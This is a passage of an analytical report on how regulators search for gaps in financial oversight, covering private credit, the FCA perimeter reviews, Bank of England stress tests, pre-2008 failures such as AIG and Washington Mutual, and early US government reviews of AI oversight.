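Private credit is lending by nonbanks on terms that the borrower negotiates with one lender or a small group. It has grown quickly, so it is a good test of the FSB's method. Suppose a fund raises $100 million from pension funds and insurers, keeps $5 million in cash and lends the other $95 million to medium-sized companies for several years. The investors cannot withdraw their money until the fund winds up.

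The fund belongs in the broad total because it is a financial institution and not a bank, and its $100 million should appear in the national accounts among other investment funds. It also clearly provides credit. Whether it stays in the narrow measure depends on the risk of a run, and one of the ratios that the FSB uses for funds makes the reason clear:

maturity transformation = (long-term assets − equity that investors cannot redeem − long-term liabilities) ÷ assets under management

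For this fund the ratio is (95 − 100 − 0) ÷ 100, or −0.05, because its long-term money more than covers its long-term loans. If the investors could withdraw at short notice, none of their equity would count as fixed. The ratio would then be 95 ÷ 100, or 0.95, meaning that almost all the loans were funded by money investors could withdraw. The FSB calculates this ratio after it has classified a fund, but it uses the same reasoning to decide whether the fund counts as open to runs.

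The fund doesn't fit the other functions either. It lends, but it does not depend on short-term funding. It is not a broker or a guarantor, and it does not package loans for sale. So it drops out, and many real private credit funds drop out for the same reasons. The FSB concedes that the narrow measure does not capture them well, and explains that it designed the measure before private assets grew so much. (If the manager sold some of the loans to a securitisation vehicle, they might come back into the measure under that function.)

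Leaving the fund out is right if runs are the only worry, because investors who cannot withdraw cannot start a run, and they will bear any losses. But the fund can still cause trouble. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) describes several layers of debt. The companies that borrow are often heavily indebted, the fund may borrow from banks, and its investors may borrow to invest in it. The fund's own debt can be modest while the total across the layers is high, and the narrow measure does not add up the layers because it classifies one type of firm at a time. Banks reported about $220 billion of credit lines to private credit funds, including undrawn amounts, and estimates from commercial data could be more than twice as large.

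Some funds are also becoming easier to leave. About 20 percent of private credit funds in the euro area are open-ended, meaning investors can redeem their shares, and around three quarters of those allow redemptions at least monthly. In the United States, managers increasingly offer funds that allow periodic withdrawals up to a limit, reportedly 5 percent of the fund's net value in some cases. In early 2026, several funds received requests above their limits, mainly from wealthy individuals. Some managers paid only up to the limit, which protected the funds' cash but, in the FSB's view, may have prompted more requests. A manager can therefore make a fund much more vulnerable to runs by changing its withdrawal terms, even if its loans stay the same.

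Many authorities cannot identify private credit funds. For the FSB's 2025 report, its members could find about $0.5 trillion of private credit, while commercial estimates were $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. None of the members' jurisdictions had a standard definition of private credit in its statistical or regulatory reports. European Union law defines a fund that mainly originates loans, but the data that regulators collect have no category for private credit funds. Authorities often could not tell whether a nonbank had made a loan itself or bought it from a bank, and some funds mixed private credit with private equity. Most authorities used rough proxies instead.

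Missing countries probably explain more of the shortfall than missing definitions. The FSB lists eight jurisdictions that broke down their estimates by type of firm, and the United States, by far the largest market, is not among them. Five months later, a separate FSB group that included the United States put the American market at about $1 trillion and the total at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, close to the commercial figures.

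Definitions still matter for tracking the market over time. The group chose a narrow one, direct lending by nonbanks to medium-sized companies, and found three broader or different ones in use. Some include the securitisation vehicles and insurers around the funds. An industry estimate that also counts farm loans and home mortgages is so large that the FSB plotted it on a separate scale running to $50 trillion. The FSB is considering further work to define the parts of the market and fill data gaps.

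### Searching the statutes for what they leave out

Function-based mapping can identify a risky firm without showing whether any regulator has power over it. A perimeter review starts from the law and lists which activities each authority covers and which activities no authority covers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, has published one regularly since 2019.

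The FCA starts with harm it comes across in its ordinary work. According to its *Perimeter Report 2020/21*, it collects data from inside its perimeter and, where it can, from outside. Staff compare the harm with the agency's legal powers. If those powers fall short, the FCA can still warn the public, share what it knows with other agencies and take what action it can, but only new legislation can move the perimeter. Its main output is therefore a public list for the government and Parliament. In its first annual report, the FCA committed to setting out what it regulates, what difficulties the boundary causes, and which of those difficulties might need a change in the law.

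The FCA's March 2026 report has 29 entries, each with a short explanation and the date when somebody first raised the issue in public. The FCA labels 15 of them as changes it needs and the other 14 as other issues outside its perimeter. Those 14 are a mix of matters the FCA is watching, limits that Parliament chose deliberately, and boundaries the FCA thinks consumers misunderstand.

An entry from April 2021 covers deposit aggregators, companies that, somewhat like Synapse, place customers' savings with several banks. In Britain this is not a regulated activity in itself, although parts of the service may be. The FCA is concerned that customers who already have an account at one of the banks could exceed the limit on deposit protection without knowing it, and that large sums could leave a bank at once. The report does not discuss what would happen if an aggregator's records were wrong, which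 was the main problem at Synapse. The FCA says only that aggregation may need to come inside the perimeter if there is concern about harm to consumers.

Other entries match other kinds of gap. The FCA's rules cover business loans only if they are below £25,000 and go to sole traders or other small unincorporated businesses, so slightly larger loans and loans to limited companies fall outside. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers, are outside its perimeter in Northern Ireland, and it has no data on how many operate there. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are split between the Gambling Commission, which covers bets on sport and politics, and the FCA, which covers bets on financial events and some climatic events.

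General-purpose AI models appear in the report for the first time. The FCA notes that people increasingly ask services such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with financial decisions. The answers are not regulated advice, and users currently have no access to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme that protect customers of regulated firms. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside the perimeter, so the same answer could be regulated or not, depending on what the company built the service to do. The FCA has not asked for a change in the law here, but wants consumers to understand the boundary. That may be reasonable while the harm is mostly bad advice, but it puts the burden on the people least likely to know where the boundary is.

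By March 2026, 17 of the 29 issues in the report had been public for more than four years. The FCA raised cryptoassets in June 2019, but the Treasury did not make the legislation that brings seven crypto activities under the FCA's control until February 2026. In September 2020, the FCA raised the danger of many financial firms relying on the same outside suppliers, such as cloud companies. Parliament granted powers over critical suppliers in 2023 and the regulators published their rules in November 2024, but the Treasury had still not designated any supplier by March 2026.

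Investment consultants, who advise pension funds on how to invest, have waited longer. The FCA referred the industry to the competition authority in 2017, and the competition authority recommended in 2018 that the FCA supervise it. In May 2025 the government said that it no longer intended to legislate, because of other priorities. The gap is still open, although the FCA described it accurately in its perimeter review and has been asking for the power for years.

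A review by one agency also tends to find the gaps that the agency itself runs into. In the United States, a council of regulators has tried starting from a product instead. In March 2022 President Biden ordered a report on digital assets from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council compared the main crypto activities with the existing powers of banking, securities and commodities regulators. In its *Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation*, published that October, it concluded that existing law covered much of the business if regulators enforced it, but named three gaps.

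The clearest gap was in the spot market for cryptoassets that are not securities, where people buy and sell the assets themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had authority over futures, but in spot trading of assets such as bitcoin it could mainly pursue fraud and manipulation after the fact. No federal regulator had general power to write rules for those spot markets on issues such as conflicts of interest or the safekeeping of customers' assets, and the council asked Congress to create that power.

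The council also warned that crypto businesses could spread their operations across affiliates with different regulators, or none, so that no regulator saw the whole business. It asked for power to supervise all the affiliates. A regulator would have needed something close to that power to catch the problems at Synapse. The council was also concerned about trading platforms that served retail customers directly and combined jobs that brokers, exchanges and clearing houses usually do separately. It was less sure how to handle these platforms, so it recommended studying them. FTX, a crypto exchange with a closely connected trading firm, collapsed less than six weeks after the report came out.

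Starting from a product made it easier to find gaps between agencies' jurisdictions. But someone had to choose the product first, and by 2022 crypto was an obvious choice.

### Running one shock through many firms

Neither method shows how firms will behave under pressure. Two firms may each look safe even though both plan to sell the same bonds to the same buyer.

Regulators can look for part of this problem in the data by measuring how far firms' portfolios overlap. Some authorities treat each portfolio as a list of holdings and calculate the cosine similarity between two lists, A and B:

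similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the amounts of asset i in each portfolio. The result is 1 if both portfolios hold the same assets in the same proportions and 0 if they share no assets. In the FSB's example, a bank has $60 million in one asset and $40 million in another, while a fund has $1.2 billion in the first and $800 million in the second. Their similarity is 1, although the fund's portfolio is 20 times the size of the bank's.

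A related calculation for the United States, using end-2021 data, found a correlation of 0.93 between the portfolios of banks and finance companies. For the other types of nonbank, the correlation with banks was between −0.48 and 0.08. Few jurisdictions have carried out such studies, partly because the studies need detailed lists of holdings, which authorities often cannot legally share across borders. Overlapping portfolios also do not establish that the owners would sell at the same time.

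By September 2022, many British pension schemes had invested in funds that used borrowing and derivatives to match the schemes' long-term obligations. When yields on British government bonds, called gilts, rose sharply that month, the value of the collateral behind this borrowing fell, and the funds had to find cash quickly. Each fund sold long-dated gilts to protect itself, but together the sales pushed prices down further and forced more sales, until the Bank of England stepped in to buy gilts. Some of the funds were based outside Britain, in Ireland and Luxembourg.

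The following year the Bank began its first system-wide exercise, which simulated a shock across many kinds of firm at once to find risks that no single supervisor sees. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, other asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank gave them all the same imaginary crisis, with ten working days of market stress that included sharp rises in government bond yields and falls in the prices of riskier assets. Each firm worked out how much cash it would need, what it would sell and whom it would expect to borrow from. The Bank could then compare the answers, and it published its final report in November 2024.

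Some nonbanks expected to get through the crisis by borrowing more in the repo market, where firms raise cash by selling bonds with a promise to buy them back. The most useful finding was that the banks they were counting on told the Bank of England they would not lend all of it. The fund's plan and the bank's limit on lending would each have looked sensible to that firm's own supervisor, so only somebody with both answers could see that the fund's plan would fail.

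The combined answers also suggested that the sterling corporate bond market could seize up, because many firms planned to sell and dealers did not want to buy much. The gilt market held up better, partly because the funds at the centre of the 2022 crisis had built bigger buffers since then. These results depend on firms predicting their own behaviour honestly and correctly, which is hard to do for a crisis that has not happened. But the results are more likely to miss mismatches than to include false ones, since firms have little reason to exaggerate how much they would need.

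The Bank is now running a similar exercise on private markets, which include private equity and private credit. According to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg story, the 46 participants include the private market managers Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, the traditional asset managers BlackRock and Fidelity International, large investors, and banks that provide finance. The scenario is a severe five-year global downturn in which interest rates reach 7 percent, British shares fall by 35 percent, and the extra interest on risky corporate loans rises by four percentage points. It also includes shocks related to AI. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) attributes the downturn to a breakdown in world trade that sharply raises inflation and puts the British economy into a deep slump.

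A five-year horizon suits private loans better than a ten-day one. The loans rarely change hands, so losses are likely to come from companies that cannot pay their interest or refinance their debts, which takes time to appear. The FSB's account of private credit suggests where a mismatch might be. Some companies have a loan from a private credit fund and an emergency credit line from a bank. The fund may also have a bank credit line, and the bank providing it relies on the fund's right to call more money from its investors, many of them insurers and pension funds. In a long downturn, companies and funds could draw on their credit lines at the same time, while funds also called for money from investors who were short of cash themselves. Each bank knows its own commitments but may not know how many other firms are counting on the same investors.

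The joint findings are not yet final. When the Bank set out the scenario in June 2026, it promised initial information in July, further reports later in the year and a final report in 2027, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the exercise was still going on in October, when the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector.

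The firms agreed to take part, and the Bank will publish only combined results, whereas its tests of individual banks name the banks. Withholding names probably makes it easier for firms to be frank, and it may be necessary to include managers that the Bank does not supervise. But if the Bank finds another plan that cannot work, the public will not learn whose plan it was.

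## Why did financial regulators miss the gaps that mattered most?

Most of the methods described so far did not exist before the 2008 financial crisis, but the evidence suggests that regulators left the worst gaps open mostly because they failed to act, not because they had no good way to search for them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress created in 2009, concluded that regulators often had the power they needed and did not use it, and that where they lacked power they could have asked for it. In several of the largest cases, officials had described the problem in writing years before the crisis.

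### A market that Congress left outside

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a bond. Traders buy and sell standardized derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchange trading in futures and options. Brooksley Born, who chaired the agency from 1996 to 1999, lost a long argument about the private market. In *Deregulation* (2011), she traces the gap in oversight to 1993, when the CFTC under an earlier chair exempted swaps that sophisticated parties negotiated individually, keeping little more than its bans on fraud and manipulation.

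Congress had already told the CFTC to study whether the private market needed more rules. Bair (1993), then a CFTC commissioner, presented the results that October and acknowledged that most of these contracts traded outside the agency's regulatory structure. A run of scandals and large losses followed, and the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, then warned that the market posed serious risks to the whole financial system.

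In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which is a document in which an agency asks questions before it proposes any rule. It put outstanding interest rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. This was the notional amount, on which the parties calculate their payments, and it greatly overstates what anyone could lose. The agency estimated the contracts' market value at $860 billion, about 3 percent of the notional amount. It asked whether the firms involved should have to register, hold capital and report their trades, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind".

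The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced their "grave concerns" the same day, according to *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an account by the watchdog group POGO based on administration papers released later. Their concern had a legal basis. The law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so if swaps counted as futures, existing swap contracts might be unenforceable. Even raising the question could unsettle the market, although the CFTC had promised to keep existing exemptions and apply new restrictions only to later contracts. Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan also argued that banking and securities supervisors already watched the dealers, and that professionals trading privately with each other needed no further rules.

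The Treasury drafted a law to stop the CFTC from acting, and Born criticised the draft before a Senate committee in July (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). In September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. It had less than $5 billion of capital and held $1.25 trillion of these contracts by notional amount. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by 14 of the firms on the other side of the fund's trades. Congress still passed the moratorium on CFTC action a few weeks later.

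The agencies had settled their disagreement by November 1999, when the heads of all four, including Born's successor, signed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets* (1999). In December 2000 Congress took their advice and passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which wrote the gap into law by removing the market from the CFTC's jurisdiction and overriding state gambling laws that might have applied to it. Better detection would have added very little here, because officials had already studied the gap, consulted the public about it and seen a near disaster in it. By June 2008 the market had grown more than sevenfold, to $672.6 trillion in notional terms.

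### AIG and a supervisor that claimed the job

Greenspan's argument depended on each big dealer having a banking or securities supervisor. American International Group (AIG) was an insurer, and its derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, mostly had no such supervisor.

The unit sold credit default swaps. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a particular bond or loan defaults, much as an insurer would. AIG guaranteed the unit's promises, and its AAA credit rating let the unit operate with little collateral. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts, found that the unit had $527 billion of these swaps at the 2007 peak. The most dangerous were roughly $80 billion of swaps on securities backed largely by subprime mortgages. AIG had insured only the safest layers of these securities and did not expect ever to pay out. But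 it had also agreed to hand over cash if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, and by September 2008 both were happening. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to keep AIG from collapsing.

State insurance departments supervised AIG's American insurance companies, and foreign regulators supervised the overseas ones. The thrift supervisor, the OTS, oversaw the parent company because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank had $1.1 billion of assets in a group with $1 trillion, whereas Countrywide had to convert a whole bank to get the OTS as its supervisor. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the inquiry commission listed AIG's selection of a weak regulator among the reasons the company failed.

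The OTS argued in its defence that Congress had given it a narrow task. Speaking as an OTS regional director in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, Finn (2010) argued that the law on thrift holding companies existed to protect the thrift and its depositors, and that the thrift had no dealings with the derivatives unit. Credit default swaps were also unregulated. The oversight panel accepted that the swaps fell outside the OTS's authority, but its source for this was a conversation with the OTS.

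The agency's own conduct weakens this defence. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the AIG bailout, *September 2008*, the OTS worked to persuade the European Union that it could act as AIG's consolidated supervisor, and promised continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. In January 2007 it learned that the EU had accepted its supervision as equivalent to Europe's own. As a result, the oversight panel found, European regulators dealt with the derivatives unit only where its business overlapped with that of a French bank that the unit owned. John Reich, a former OTS director, later told the commission that he was never sure what authority the OTS had over the unit, which he thought had slipped through a regulatory gap.

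OTS examiners made a limited review of the unit in July 2007 and wrongly decided that the risk in its swaps was too small to measure. Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral a week later. By March 2008 the OTS was warning AIG that the company's oversight of the unit lacked independence and transparency, according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). But in August the OTS still told the New York Fed that it was generally comfortable with AIG's access to cash. The New York Fed's analysts correctly disagreed, but they had formed a team to study AIG only that month. AIG's annual reports had described the swaps and given their total size, so the OTS could have started asking questions much earlier.

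The gap explains only part of the collapse, because AIG's life insurers, which state regulators supervised, made much the same bet as the unregulated business. They lent out securities in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage bonds. By the end of September 2008, about $40 billion of these bonds were worth $23.5 billion, and the borrowers of the securities wanted their cash back.

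### Vehicles that banks kept off their books

Banks also moved lending off their balance sheets. A bank would set up a separate company, known as a conduit or a structured investment vehicle, which bought mortgage securities and other loans. The vehicle paid for them by selling short-term debt to investors such as money market funds. To reassure these investors, the bank often promised to lend to the vehicle if it could not sell new debt.

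Capital rules made these promises cheap. A bank normally had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of its ordinary loans, or $8 million for every $100 million. In 2004 the American banking agencies set the charge for short-term promises to these vehicles at a tenth of that:

$100 million × 10% × 8% = $0.8 million

The difference made sense if the bank would only cover brief cash shortages. But investors were most likely to stop buying a vehicle's debt when they doubted the loans behind it, which was also when the bank would lose money by supporting the vehicle. They stopped buying in the summer of 2007. That December, Citigroup alone took about $49 billion of vehicle assets onto its balance sheet.

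Before 2008, each bank's supervisors knew that the bank had promised to support these vehicles, because the agencies had written the rule that set how much capital banks had to hold against such promises. The agencies mistakenly classified a credit risk as a cash-flow risk. Law professor Philipp Paech writes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that a shadow banking sector of some $60 trillion operated almost entirely out of regulators' sight. That is only partly true of these vehicles, although investors could see little and no authority was adding up the promises across all the banks.

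### Washington Mutual and the 545 findings

The OTS was clearly responsible for supervising Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008. With more than $300 billion in assets, it was the largest institution the OTS supervised. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) reconstructs what the OTS knew.

Between 2003 and 2008, OTS examiners sent the bank 193 memoranda containing 545 findings. From 2003 to 2005 they judged its underwriting of home loans, its main business, less than satisfactory. They questioned incomes that borrowers stated on loan documents, and later found that the bank had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff to oversee more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. The examiners were not short of time, and their hours on the bank rose from about 17,800 for the 2003 examination to more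 than 31,000 in 2007. Yet they rated the bank 2, or fundamentally sound, every year from 2001 to 2007, and the OTS never took formal action over its lending.

When the OTS did act, in 2008, Washington Mutual had a large say in the terms. A bank employee drafted the board resolution that the OTS asked for that March, and it dealt mainly with short-term funding. Two OTS managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it. The bank did not sign a stronger agreement until 7 September, after it had persuaded the OTS to drop an outside review of its board. Depositors then withdrew $16.7 billion in eight days, and the OTS closed the bank on 25 September.

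One explanation is that the OTS depended on Washington Mutual for money. The bank paid 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fee income, and the agency's director called it his "biggest constituent", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, which reported on a Senate investigation. The examiners instead said they thought a downgrade would be hard to justify while the bank was making money and its loans were performing. But under the OTS's own handbook, profits and low recent losses were not enough when a bank was taking a lot of credit risk.

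Fees can't fully explain the gaps, because the Federal Reserve was also passive about mortgages and was not funded by lenders' fees. A 1994 law let it set rules for mortgages from all lenders, including those without a bank charter. Born recounts that Fed staff, lenders and consumer groups all told the Fed about abuses, and that one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, wanted stronger rules. The Fed's general counsel later explained that "the mind-set was there should be no regulation". In 2010 John Dugan, then head of the OCC, blamed poor underwriting by barely regulated nonbank lenders and asked for minimum standards covering every mortgage lender (OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Testifies Before the FCIC* (2010)). The 1994 law had let the Fed write something close to that for more than a decade before the crisis.

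At Washington Mutual, the FDIC had a much stronger incentive to act, since it insured the deposits and estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion. It noticed growing risk in late 2004 and asked each year from 2005 to 2008 to join examinations. But an agreement between the agencies required it to show that the risk was high before it could look at the bank's records on site, and it needed those records to show that. The OTS resisted, and limited the FDIC's review of home loan files even after granting more access. The two agencies agreed on a rating of 4 only seven days before the bank failed. The FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund.

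### Two failures after the reforms

Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. It had used total return swaps, in which a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client for a fee, so it could bet on companies without appearing among their shareholders. In a year its capital had grown from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion, and its total bets to about $160 billion, concentrated in a few companies. When some of those shares fell, Archegos could not pay its banks, which together lost more than $10 billion.

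Each bank could see its own trades with Archegos but not the other banks' trades, and Archegos lied about them. A jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024. Regulators knew this kind of risk from Long-Term Capital Management's near-collapse in 1998, but they lacked data on Archegos's positions. Dodd-Frank had required the SEC in 2010 to collect data on swaps of this type, but dealers did not have to start reporting them until November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed. Archegos also did not have to register as an investment adviser, because Dodd-Frank excludes family offices, which manage one family's money. Credit Suisse, which lost $5.5 billion, did know enough to act. Its own inquiry found that Archegos had breached the bank's risk limits for months.

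The Bank of England had partly foreseen the British crisis of September 2022, when pension schemes' borrowing forced them to sell government bonds into a falling market. In 2018 its financial stability committee examined how pension funds and other investors would meet sudden demands for cash on their derivatives. It judged that they could do so in a severe but plausible shock, and called for closer monitoring. The rise in long-term yields in 2022 far exceeded anything in the previous two decades, and the Bank spent £19.3 billion on bonds to stop the forced sales.

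The weakest part of the market was the pooled funds that many smaller schemes share. They made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the market, but they could not collect cash from all their investors quickly enough. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes' trustees, the FCA oversaw the British managers, and Irish and Luxembourg authorities oversaw many of the funds. The consultants who advised trustees on the strategy were, and still are, outside the FCA's perimeter. No British authority had regular and complete information on how large a rise in yields the funds could survive. Each regulator could have asked for more information, but none was responsible for the whole arrangement.

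### More categories, more choices

In their history of the regulatory perimeter, Vardoulakis and colleagues at the Federal Reserve see a structural cause of such failures in how Congress writes financial statutes. Before the 1980s, Congress mostly wrote short statutes with broad terms such as "bank" and "deposit" that left agencies considerable discretion. Since then, it has usually kept the old definitions, added new categories beside them and spelled out the rules for each. Vardoulakis and colleagues count roughly 30 new categories in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, insurers and securities firms combine. Dodd-Frank kept more than 50 existing categories unchanged and added over 80. A 2018 law that relaxed some of Dodd-Frank's requirements added 18 more and repealed none.

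Each new definition gives a careful firm another boundary to plan around. AIG became a thrift holding company by opening a tiny thrift. Archegos is perhaps better evidence, because the exclusion for family offices came from the law that was supposed to repair the system. Vardoulakis and colleagues write that there have arguably been four financial crises since Congress adopted this approach, and that in each, important firms or activities lay outside the regulatory perimeter and regulators lacked clear and well-funded authority over them.

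Congress also added categories before it had a full explanation of the crisis. It passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, six months before the inquiry commission reported. At a hearing the next year, Senator Richard Shelby complained that lawmakers had written more than 2,300 pages without a firm grasp of the facts (Senate Banking Committee's *Reviewing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's Final Report* (2011)). Shelby opposed the law, but his complaint about the timing is fair. But a legislature that waits for a full explanation may find that the public has lost interest in reform.

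This theory does not fit every case. Washington Mutual was clearly a thrift, which is a fully supervised category, and the banking agencies themselves decided how to treat off-balance-sheet vehicles. Broader terms would not necessarily have helped either. In 1998 the CFTC had a broad term, "futures", and the other agencies objected because it might be read to cover swaps. An agency that tried to apply a broad term this way today would also have to persuade judges, who no longer defer to its reading of the law.

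### What stopped action

Regulators missed these gaps for five reasons: missing data, no mandate, weak incentives, wrong categories, and failure to act on what they knew. Most cases involved more than one.

| Case | What officials knew beforehand | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | The gap, its growth and a near disaster | No mandate, by Congress's choice | Knowledge without action before 2000 |
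| AIG's derivatives unit | That it sold swaps, but not how dangerous they were | Wrong category: the parent of a thrift | No clear mandate, missing expertise |
| Off-balance-sheet vehicles | The banks' promises and their capital treatment | Wrong category: a cash-flow risk | No total across banks |
| Washington Mutual | Most of its weaknesses, repeatedly | Weak incentive | Knowledge without action, FDIC denied data |
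| Abusive mortgage lending | Widespread reports of abuse | Knowledge without action | Belief that markets would correct it |
| Archegos | The general danger, but not the positions | No data | Wrong category: a family office |
| British pension funds | The general danger, but not the weakest funds | No data | Responsibility split among regulators |

In four of the seven cases, officials knew the essential facts beforehand. In the other three, they knew that a danger of that kind existed but not its size or location. A better search might have helped with Archegos and the pension funds, and possibly with AIG, where someone would have had to ask who was watching the derivatives unit and compare the answers.

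The phrase "knowledge without action" describes regulators' failure more than it explains it. Officials who know about a harm and do nothing may lack an incentive to act, or may sincerely believe that the harm is small or will correct itself. These causes need different remedies. Changing who paid the OTS's fees might have made it stricter, but would not have changed Federal Reserve officials' views on mortgages.

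### Allowing for hindsight

All seven cases are failures, which seriously weakens the evidence. Supervisors write so many warnings that investigators who start from a collapse will almost always find somebody who warned of it, and nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that received hundreds of findings and survived. Whalen's model of charter conversions had a similar problem, since most of the banks it flagged did not convert.

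Washington Mutual's file looks less damning when read in chronological order. Examiners issued 25 criticisms, the most serious kind of finding, in 2003, 11 in each of the next two years, 3 in 2006 and 1 in 2007, before the number rose to 16 in 2008. In 2006 and 2007 they also judged that most of the bank's home loan underwriting had improved to marginally or generally satisfactory, although its subprime lending had not. An official reading the file in 2007 could reasonably have thought the bank was improving. The inspectors general themselves called it speculative to conclude that earlier action would have saved the bank.

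The CFTC's 1998 warning was also partly lucky. Its figures covered interest rate and currency contracts, which did comparatively little harm in the crisis. Credit default swaps did much more, and AIG sold its first only in 1998. Peter Wallison, a member of the inquiry commission, argued in a dissent that the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause of the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). That is hard to reconcile with the AIG bailout. The CFTC had probably not foreseen the danger from credit default swaps, but it had asked whether dealers should hold capital and report their trades, and AIG's unit badly needed both requirements.

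Warnings that do not come true are easy to forget. In October 2018 the Bank of England's committee pointed out that the global market in leveraged loans, which are loans to heavily indebted companies, was larger than the American subprime mortgage market had been in 2006 and was growing as fast. Leveraged loans came through the shock of 2020 without a comparable collapse, though central banks helped by supporting markets. In 2018 the same committee was fairly reassured about pension funds, which later needed a rescue. A regulator that had acted on the stronger warning would have concentrated on leveraged loans instead of pension funds.

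It is fairer to judge officials by whether they broke a standard that applied at the time, because that does not depend on knowing what happened next. By this test the OTS did badly over Washington Mutual, since its own policy called for formal action when an institution kept failing to make promised corrections. With AIG, it fell short of the continuous reviews it had promised Europe. The SEC took more than eleven years to begin collecting the swap data that Congress had ordered. The regulators who opposed the CFTC in 1998 did somewhat better. They were judging how a young market would develop, and a reasonable person could have agreed with them, at least until Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed that September.

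## How have governments and researchers searched for gaps in AI oversight?

No AI company files anything like a bank's quarterly report, so most searches for gaps in AI oversight have relied on documents. Governments have asked agencies to list their powers and devised tests for when a new law is needed. Researchers have counted the gaps that scholars describe and compared the text of laws with the technology. Most of these efforts happened only once, unlike the FCA's yearly perimeter report.

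### Asking American agencies what they control

In February 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies with regulatory powers to review their authority over AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking, sent detailed instructions in November 2020. Its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06) gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit a plan and post it on their websites.

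The method resembles a perimeter review done by questionnaire. Each agency would describe its own authority over AI, and anyone could then compare the answers to look for gaps. OMB's template had five fields: statutes that let the agency regulate AI, information it already collected about AI, AI uses within its authority, existing rules that hindered AI, and regulations it was planning.

Even perfect answers would have revealed little about gaps in oversight. The field on statutes covered only statutes for regulating AI "specifically", and few statutes in 2020 mentioned AI at all. An agency with broad powers over cars or medical devices could reasonably have left the field blank. The template also had no place to report harms that an agency had noticed but could not address, which are the subject of the FCA's perimeter reports.

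OMB limited the exercise to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do specialised tasks. Yet its technical appendix warned that an AI application might pursue its goals in ways people had not intended, harming security and safety. People now have much the same worry about AI agents. An agency that took the warning seriously could have recorded this risk in the template only if the system already fell under its powers.

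Few agencies answered. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), posted three months after the deadline, is one sentence stating that the department "has no information" in response. That may have been accurate, given how narrow the question was and how little the department regulates. When researchers at Stanford University checked in late 2022, about 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan had not done so. The researchers could confirm from public sources that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements in federal AI laws and orders.

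Some agencies may have sent OMB plans that they never posted, which the researchers could not have seen. The presidency also changed hands four months before the deadline, and the new administration had little reason to follow up on its predecessor's questions. Whatever the reason, nobody could compare unpublished plans, so the exercise failed as a search for gaps.

### What federal policy asks of agencies now

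Federal instructions on AI have since changed direction twice. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order with more than 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget then issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and acquire AI, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

Agencies had become better at answering by then. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that 55 agencies had published plans or formal statements about their own use of AI, and that 19 of the 24 largest had met the deadline. So agencies can complete a questionnaire, at least when it deals with something they run and OMB is likely to follow up.

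The two memoranda of April 2025 kept that focus on the government's own AI. National Law Review's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2025) describes one on using AI and one on buying it. OMB requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, whose use could significantly affect the public, and to have a plan for stopping a system that performs badly. An agency can meet these requirements without considering what private companies do with AI.

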